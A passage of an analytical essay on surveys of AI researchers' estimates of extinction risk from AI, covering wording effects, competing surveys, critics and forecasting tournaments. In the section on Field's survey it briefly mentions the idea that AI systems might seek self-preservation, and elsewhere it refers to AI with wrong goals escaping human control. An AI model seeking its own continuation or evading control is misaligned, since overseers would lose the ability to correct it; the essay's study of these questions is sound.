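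(1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4% + 655 × 14.4%) / 2,637 ≈ 17%

One would expect the extinction question to produce the lower number, for two reasons. First, "extremely bad" can include catastrophes that fall short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Second, respondents assumed in the five-outcome question that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, but in the extinction question they could allow for the possibility that it is never built.

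Grace and colleagues describe the answers to all these questions as "mostly consistent". That is true of the medians, which were 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth, but the means differed by nearly a factor of two.

The answer format may explain part of the gap. In the five-outcome question, every point given to the worst outcome has to come from the other four, so respondents who want to express some hope have fewer points left for the worst outcome. The extinction question has a single empty box and no such trade-off. Its position may also matter, because it came at the end of the survey, after some respondents had rated the eleven worrying scenarios.

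There are also more innocent explanations. AI that falls short of HLMI might still cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a virus. A few respondents may also think that permanent rule by machines would be good for people overall, and could then consistently give disempowerment a high probability and "extremely bad" a low one. It is unlikely that many reasoned this way.

### How far wording moved the dates

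The questions about dates show how unsettled these researchers' opinions can be. The 2023 survey's forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. This puzzling gap, 69 years in 2023, was also present in the 2016 survey.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the HLMI and occupations questions differ. They point out that only respondents given the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those given the occupations question first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made complete automation seem more remote. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations.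 Or they may have given the date when employers would actually replace everyone, although the instructions ruled this out.

Another change of wording had a large effect even though the subject stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the forecast built from the first group's answers, HLMI reached a 50% chance of existing after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

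These figures come from curves that the team fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. The raw answers show the same thing more directly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, lists the medians for each group:

| Subject | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 20 | 30% |
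| Full automation of labour (all occupations) | 70 | 2% |

The two figures for HLMI should match but don't. If the typical researcher puts an even chance of HLMI 20 years away, the median probability for 20 years should be 50%, but researchers asked for that probability gave a median of 30%. The difference is larger in the right-hand column, where asking about occupations instead of tasks reduced the median probability from 30% to 2%. The extinction question also asks for a probability, so this drop is the better guide to how much rewording might change its answers.

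Adamczewski regards tasks and occupations as two framings of one question. He notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. He still thinks a combined figure is useful, partly because readers otherwise choose the date they like. He gives the two framings equal weight, uses medians, and arrives at 2073 for an even chance. He also checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

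By comparison, answers to the three versions of the extinction question agree quite well, and AI Impacts takes this as evidence that the result is robust. It is some evidence, but the test is not very demanding, because the three versions are worded almost identically, describe the same outcome and ask for a percentage. Of the four wordings, only the five-outcome question has a substantially different format, and its mean was about half as high.

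### Percentages and odds

A much more demanding test of wording produced a far larger effect, though the respondents were not AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023, together with a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

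In a follow-up survey, Karger's team first showed people from the same sample some examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the new estimate was lower by a factor of

15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

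For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues report a similar drop of nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost a million times.

The graduates can't have had a firm opinion about the probability of extinction. They seem to have had a feeling, perhaps that it was possible but unlikely, and chosen a number that looked small on the scale in front of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 looks small. After reading that lightning kills one person in 300,000, you would probably give a much lower probability for the end of humanity.

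The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it is unclear which mattered more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributed the effect to the odds format, since people mostly see odds used for very rare events such as winning the lottery. Another attributed it to the examples and proposed testing this with two more groups. One would see rare events with their chances written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see common events with their chances written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

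An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the experts in the tournament, most of whom already had views on the subject. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than the original, which was nearly a millionfold, could still be very large. If AI researchers' answers fell by a factor of only a thousand, the median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

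Wording and format also make it risky to compare the survey with other polls that borrow its questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard University that adapted the general version of the question. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. But the pollsters added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of an empty box. They also ran the poll more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, among people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

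### Would AI researchers' answers collapse too?

Grace discusses the experiment in her answers to critics for AI Impacts, where she considers whether people who answer 5% mean a much smaller chance. She gives several reasons for thinking this is unlikely to be a big problem.

Grace first argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. That is a good reply to the theory that respondents rounded up. But Karger's graduates also had a median of 5% for extinction, and they went on to give 1 in 15 million. They probably had no number in mind until they saw the question, rather than a tiny one that they rounded up. Grace's argument doesn't rule out that the same was true of some AI researchers.

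She also appeals to the rest of the answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, then either the many respondents who gave numbers like 10% or 50% also meant tiny ones, or their answers were sincere and only those around 5% were confused. Both would be odd. This argument is more persuasive, at least for the highest answers, because someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility doesn't write 50%, though a person who has no idea might. It doesn't show that the median can be taken literally, because those who wrote 5% could be the people with the weakest opinions.

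She also argues that researchers who have thought more about the subject don't give lower numbers. In 2023 their median answer to the extinction question was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If a few examples of rare events could bring estimates down to one in millions, she would expect people who had spent years on the topic to have seen such examples and lowered their estimates.

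It is her best argument, but it has a gap that Grace and colleagues acknowledge for a related result. People may think a lot about AI's effects because they are already worried, so their higher numbers don't show that thinking raises estimates. Thinking about AI also doesn't necessarily involve comparing it with lightning. Still, researchers who already have a view are less likely to take a number from the scale than those new to the question. Those who had hardly thought about the subject are the most likely to take one. Their median of 5% is the survey's best evidence against the claim that activists produced the result, but it is also the figure that critics can most easily dismiss as meaning very little.

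Grace points out that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. The lightning example is also an anchor, and a very low one. People who see only rare events as examples may give too small a probability to something that isn't rare. The experiment shows that the graduates' 5% was not a stable belief, but it doesn't show that the true risk, or even their considered opinion, is 1 in 15 million.

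AI Impacts could settle most of this in its next survey. It already asks random groups of several hundred researchers different versions of the extinction question. One group could answer in percentages as before, another in percentages after reading examples of rare events, a third in odds without examples, and a fourth in odds with them. If all four medians were between 2% and 10%, the experiment with graduates would no longer be a serious objection. If the fourth median was 1 in 100,000, newspapers would no longer have good reason to report the 5% figure.

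For now, the survey is better evidence of which researchers think the risk is higher than of the exact probabilities they assign to it. Given the same question format, some researchers answered 0% and others above 25%, and that difference is probably real even if the exact percentages are unreliable. The claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at about 5% depends on the scale used for the answers.

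### Dietterich and van Erven on the assumptions

Tom Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected to the instruction to assume HLMI. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher assumes anyone will build a machine that can outperform people at every task. He thought that with that assumption in place, people could use almost any result to support alarming conclusions.

A conditional question is fair in itself. An engineer who doesn't believe a dam will burst can still estimate how many people would drown if it did. The problem is that writers have often quoted the 5% without its condition, and Dietterich is right to worry about that. But "almost any result" goes too far, since a median of 0% would have been very reassuring.

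His objection also doesn't explain the survey's main finding, because respondents to the extinction question didn't have to assume HLMI and gave answers at least as high as those who did. Few respondents ruled out HLMI. In the raw answers that Adamczewski published, about 85% of those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years put it at 10% or more. But people who reject the idea of HLMI may have declined to take part, as Dietterich did.

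Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how AI would cause it. He also said it was unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that existential risk deserves at least one survey, but that doesn't address his criticism.

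His criticism fits some of the questions better than others. The definition of HLMI sets a level of ability, though a very general one, and the 100-year version sets a time limit. But in the general version, "future AI advances" could mean almost anything. If two respondents both answer 5%, the survey would record them as agreeing, even though one may be thinking of a runaway machine and the other of a laboratory virus.

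The survey describes mechanisms elsewhere, in eleven scenarios. Besides the AI with the wrong goals, these include a dangerous group using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, which 73% of respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern. But respondents rated their concern, not the probability of each scenario, so the ratings can't be used to divide the 5% by cause.

Would a more specific question have produced lower numbers? The one version that comes close to naming a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest median and mean. If AI Impacts had described that danger in vivid detail, the answers might have been higher still. A question that took people through the mechanism step by step could have the opposite effect. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and a respondent gives each an even chance once the previous ones have happened. The result is

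0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

which may be well below what the same person would have written in a single box. Van Erven's proposal would make the answers easier to interpret, but it would not free them from framing effects.

### How much of the 5% is extinction?

Grace acknowledges in her answers to critics for AI Impacts that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to a severe loss of human power or another very bad outcome. The share that refers to extinction may be low. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems than about extinction.

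She deliberately included disempowerment to cover every scenario that would in effect be the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. But she acknowledges that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead readers, partly because the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" may make people think of weapons and viruses, whereas disempowerment could also happen slowly and without violence, if people handed one decision after another to machines until they could no longer take them back.

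The wording also leaves unclear what counts as disempowerment "of the human species". If a dictator used AI to rule the world forever, respondents might disagree about whether that qualifies, because most people would have lost their power but a human would still be in charge.

Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would solve most of this problem. A researcher who answers 5% to the question as worded might put 4% on extinction and 1% on disempowerment, or 0.1% on extinction and 4.9% on disempowerment. In both cases, reporting "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" would overstate the researcher's estimate. The probability of extinction alone can't exceed the probability of extinction or disempowerment, so the median answer of 5% is an upper limit on the median probability respondents would give for extinction alone.

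## What other surveys of AI experts found

Grace led every survey that produced a median of 5%. If that figure reflects what AI researchers think, another team should get a similar result by asking similar people a similar question. One team has tried this, and its median was 2%. Most other surveys of AI experts used a different kind of question, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 5% figure, though people have cited them as evidence both for and against it.

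### A median of 2% in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of researchers who published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, the two venues that Grace's team used in 2016 and 2022. Zhang's team contacted 2,652 researchers in autumn 2019 and received 524 responses (20%), some of them in March 2020, after the team had corrected a technical error that had left questions out. Zhang's team also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 replied.

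Across both groups, 373 people answered the five-outcome question. The medians were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad", all within four points of the 2016 results. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, so the claim that a typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of that outcome was false for this group.

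The definition of HLMI may account for part of the difference. For the new respondents, it meant machines that could together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. Such machines would be less capable than those defined in Grace's surveys, so they might seem less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues gave the people surveyed in 2016 the old definition again and found no significant difference between the two groups' overall outlook. But with at most 84 people in one group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

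They measured this outlook with a score in which "on balance good" counts as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. The extreme outcomes presumably count as 2 and −2, because the means that Grace later published for 2016 then give exactly the score that Zhang's team reports for that year:

2 × 0.27 + 0.30 − 0.14 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.52

The score for 2019 was 0.59, and the difference from 2016 could be due to chance. The average outlook had therefore barely changed. The median for the worst outcome had fallen by more than half, but probably because medians move easily between small round numbers. The same calculation gives 0.29 for 2022 and 0.39 for 2023, so the 2019 respondents were the most hopeful of the four groups.

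The 2019 result is also relevant to the suspicion that funders who worry about AI get alarming answers. Zhang and Allan Dafoe had both worked on the 2016 survey, and their supporters in 2019 included Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Yet their 2019 survey had the lowest median of any that used this question.

### How likely is "plausible"?

In May and June 2022, just before and during Grace's second survey, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed their fellow language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed that it is "plausible" for the decisions of AI systems to cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. There was no neutral option, but respondents could call a question ill-posed or say they knew too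 little to answer.

The survey targeted people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The team counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327, or about 5%, took part. The team advertised the survey openly instead of inviting everyone on a list, so this isn't a response rate in the usual sense. More than a third of respondents found the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. People who like arguing about AI online were probably overrepresented, and they may hold stronger views in either direction.

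The 36% is hard to convert into a probability. In Grace's 2022 survey, three quarters of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability above 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%. If language researchers held similar views, many who saw some chance of catastrophe must have thought it too small to call plausible. The statement also differs from the extinction question. It covers catastrophes as bad as nuclear war, which humanity could survive, but only if they result from a machine's decisions, so it excludes a virus that terrorists designed with AI.

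Michael and colleagues thought that 36% understated how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts, because some commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war. That is reasonable for negative impacts in general, but the comments suggest less concern about extinction, since people who find nuclear war too strong a comparison are unlikely to expect something worse.

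Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed with the statement about nuclear war more often than respondents as a whole. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, women expected less extreme outcomes than men. The two fields may differ, or agreement with the statement may partly reflect distrust of how people use AI, which is how the team that found the higher figures explained them.

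Coverage of the figure soon left out that the respondents worked in language processing. Fortune (2023) described them as "experts in A.I. and computer science" and reported that 36% were warning of harm.

### Optimistic professors

In July and August 2023, the polling company Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors at 65 leading American universities for the news site Axios and Syracuse University. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reports 213 respondents, while Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey* reports 218. Neither gives a response rate.

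About one in five professors predicted that AI would "definitely" stay under human control. The rest were split between those who thought it would probably stay under control and those who thought it probably or definitely would not. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Axios that "the threat of a human-crushing AI" did not concern most of the leading voices. Someone who disagreed with him could have said that four in five professors would not rule out losing control of AI. Neither statement implies the other, because the professors were predicting whether people would lose control, not whether this would do harm.

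The second round of Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*, with 216 professors, began on 25 October 2023, the day after AI Impacts closed its own survey. Of the professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% were extremely pessimistic (Generation Lab, 2023). In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so the two groups seem to have had a similar general outlook. Nearly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Generation Lab did not ask about this, but its professors might have answered similarly.

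### The one thing that worries researchers most

The result that sceptics can most easily cite against the 5% comes from University College London. In June and July 2024, a team there surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. About 126 answers (3.4%) were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

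Ananya Karanam, a team member, drew a stronger conclusion in an article for the public headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". But a person can be concerned about several things and still name only one. A parent who worries most about a child's grades may also fasten the seat belt because they think there is a small chance of a serious car accident.

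The 3.4% also leaves out some answers that fall under the extinction question. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and for disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could be in up to three categories. This is still a small minority, but it is more than twice the published figure and not far below the share for malicious use.

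The ranking matches the AI Impacts survey of 2023, in which false information also caused more concern than a powerful AI with the wrong goals. The gap between people's worries and their probabilities is harder to explain. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If they all meant this literally, one would expect far more than one researcher in thirty to name it as their greatest worry, because few other harms are as serious as a one-in-ten chance of human extinction. Perhaps the two samples differed, or researchers worry more about problems that they see every day. Many of those who write 10% may also not really believe it, or may never have considered what it would imply. The London survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it is a reason to be cautious about taking the percentages at face value.

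O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities. They argue that forecasts hide researchers' uncertainty and imply that researchers have privileged access to the future. They also write that the AI Impacts survey "doesn't allow for alternative framings of risk or concern". That is wrong, because the survey's eleven scenarios included inequality, misinformation and other present-day harms.

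AI Impacts has in turn criticised the London survey, partly for its 4% response rate. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited (7.6%) started the questionnaire, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses (4.3%). The fairest comparison is the share of invited people who finished, which was 5.3% for the London survey and 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts also called the choice of people to invite "not transparent". The 2026 paper largely answers this complaint by listing the subject categories and dates the team used and stating that the team picked the invited authors at random.

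Although the paper is from March 2026, the answers are from mid-2024. They are less than a year newer than those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and can't show how researchers reacted to anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### Concerned, but also unconvinced

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind these differences of opinion. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, two of which are especially relevant:

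- "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks": 77% agreed.
- "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated": 43% agreed.

If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% of respondents agreed with both, because 77% and 43% add up to 120%. The two answers are consistent. Someone who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 3%, and has heard that it's almost certain, could think that the risk is overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about it.

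About 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety, and Field had recruited some of them through an AI safety fellowship. They were much less likely than the other respondents to think the risks were overstated. But their answers do not explain why 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, since academics also agreed, with an average score of 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Field found that opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. The first group knew less about AI safety theory, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of their scepticism. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with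 the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's experiment is further evidence against the explanation, since respondents hardly changed their minds after reading a short text about AI risk, though one text may be too little to have an effect.

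Several larger surveys also measured attitudes. AAAI (2025) published a report by 24 senior researchers, including Oren Etzioni, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, along with a survey of 475 people in its community, about a fifth of them students. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that only a minority wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control such systems. These majority views are compatible with very different estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 0.1% or 20%.

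The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. O'Donovan's team reports that the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. The same paper describes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, with a response rate of 8%. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Similarly, AI Impacts found that many optimists also take the worst outcomes seriously, but "high risks" in Bao's survey could refer to anything from lost jobs to extinction.

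### One researcher in five surveys

A researcher could expect AI to do more good than harm, be annoyed by faked videos, and put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%. The table shows how such a researcher would probably have answered each survey, and how a reader who saw only that answer would describe her.

| Survey | What it asks for | Her likely answer | How she would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
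| Zhang and colleagues | A probability | 5% | More worried than most |
| Michael and colleagues | Whether a catastrophe is plausible | Yes or no, depending on what she means by "plausible" | Worried or unworried |
| Generation Lab | Optimism or pessimism | Somewhat optimistic | Unworried |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Her greatest worry | Misinformation | Unworried |
| Field | Whether researchers should be concerned | Agree | Worried |

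Only the first survey could reveal her 5% estimate, but a question about probabilities would not show that she seldom thinks about extinction. Asking people whether they agree with a concern makes worry look common because agreeing is easy, while asking for their greatest worry makes it look rare because they have to choose one worry over all the others.

Both sides tend to leave out the survey results that don't suit them. In her answers to critics for AI Impacts, Grace discusses the London survey's methods twice without mentioning that only 3% of its respondents worried most about existential risk. O'Donovan's team quotes and criticises her extinction question without reporting the answers. Their review of earlier surveys of researchers also omits Field's 77% and the 36% of language researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible.

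The 2% from 2019 is an even more awkward omission for advocates, because it answers almost the same question as the 5%. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, asks for recent surveys with "a similar result" to Grace's 5%. It lists the survey by Zhang's team as one the writer already knows, but does not give its median.

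## Whether researchers' guesses are evidence about the risk

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers' opinions might provide little evidence about the danger, because researchers have never seen machines that outperform people at everything. A poll of doctors about a common illness is good evidence about the illness because doctors have treated many cases and seen how they ended.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

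Building AI and predicting its effects are different skills. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape AI's future. They also cite research in which specialists forecast poorly within their own subjects. Tom Dietterich told Scientific American that he didn't think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey didn't ask them to back up their predictions.

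In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might convince a doubter, and argue that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past cases, as an insurer does when pricing a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. People have compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and human extinction to the extinction of animals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from either comparison whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

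A forecaster can also work from a theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the risk by counting small impacts, extrapolating to the rare large ones, and calculating how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

That leaves the forecaster's own record, and here Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be long enough. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This person will be wildly wrong about one-in-a-million events, but the usual scoring rules hardly punish the error. Under the more sensitive of two common rules, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. The number depends on the fourth power of the lowest figure the forecaster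 will give, so for someone who never went below 5% it would be roughly

1 / 0.05⁴ = 160,000

No AI researcher will ever make that many forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that aggregate numbers from a survey of researchers "should be ignored by policymakers".

The scoring argument shows that we couldn't detect an inflated estimate, not that the estimates are inflated. The argument that they are inflated relies on selection: people often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and someone who believes this will find it easier to imagine a catastrophe. This argument leaves out reasons why researchers might underestimate the danger, on the ground that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. But who has to justify their numbers has no bearing on how large the risk is.

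They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks "by how much?" in her reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that everybody in the debate is forecasting, and that those who call a risk "negligible" are only doing it less precisely. She also defends forecasts of events without close precedents. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened. But those forecasters could revise their numbers daily as events unfolded, which a conference author who answers one questionnaire cannot do. Her example therefore supports continuous forecasting much better than it supports the surveys.

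### What a guess can still show

Writing for AI Impacts, Grace gives two reasons to collect researchers' answers, without claiming that they are reliable forecasts. One is that they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The other is that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

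The essay's objections don't apply to her first reason, because it concerns only what researchers believe. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept using the numbers this way, though they doubt that numbers are needed. They mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described her views as techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Other people would treat a 15% chance as an emergency.

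I think one can go a little further than Grace does here without trusting anyone's percentages.

The surveys are evidence that AI researchers have no widely accepted reason for ruling out a catastrophe caused by machines. Nuclear engineers know that a power station can't explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel isn't enriched enough. If AI researchers knew of a comparable reason why machines could never cause a catastrophe, most of them would have answered 0%, but in 2022 only a quarter did. That evidence doesn't help us choose between estimates of 1% and 20%.

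Her second reason depends on how the errors arise. Averaging many guesses cancels out individual mistakes but not mistakes that everyone shares. Changes in wording shifted whole groups of respondents in the same direction, which suggests that some of their errors are shared. Grace and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and say that even the combined answer to a single question may not be an accurate guide.

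Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with "urgent more dedicated analysis". Dietterich wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, so the two largely agree on what to do next.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came closer to what Dietterich had in mind. From June to October, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. About half were experts on such subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. Participants wrote their reasons, argued in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts.

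Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. With so few experts, their 3% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10%. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, but not disempowerment. Both figures should therefore be lower than the conference authors' 5%, even if everyone held the same views.

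There are reasons to doubt both groups' judgment. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Another reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on very different questions.

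The institute also tried to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can check for decades, by scoring participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar warns against making too much of this, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot.

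Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because an embarrassing result was so remote. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

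Four months may have been too short, since participants had dozens of other questions to answer. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore had 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, discuss only this subject for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that politicians and the public had begun to notice the issue.

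Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and how fast. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that at least one of a set of terrible outcomes would happen within the next thousand years. The set included extinction and the loss of half the population.

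After all this work, the two estimates for 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 150. A conference author's answer at the end of a fifteen-minute questionnaire seems unlikely to settle the matter. But the choice of number may also matter less than it seems. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who had to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks gave AI the largest share.

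### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

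The experts may have done better here because they expect more change of every kind. They also overestimated green technology by more than the superforecasters did. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. These results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that if we trust anyone's numbers, they should be the superforecasters'. They don't support the experts' view of extinction either, because accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

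The conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts also made forecasts that we can now check. In 2023 they estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, meaning that a leading laboratory could get it to do the task within a year if it tried. Two of the tasks were proving publishable mathematical theorems and solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Grace and colleagues write that respondents expected AI to produce a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do either. Since respondents expected the novel after 2023, their dates for an even chance of the two mathematical tasks can't have been much earlier than 2043.

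Both arrived by 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it, for the time being, the year's most important result in his field. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was also found with AI and appeared that month.

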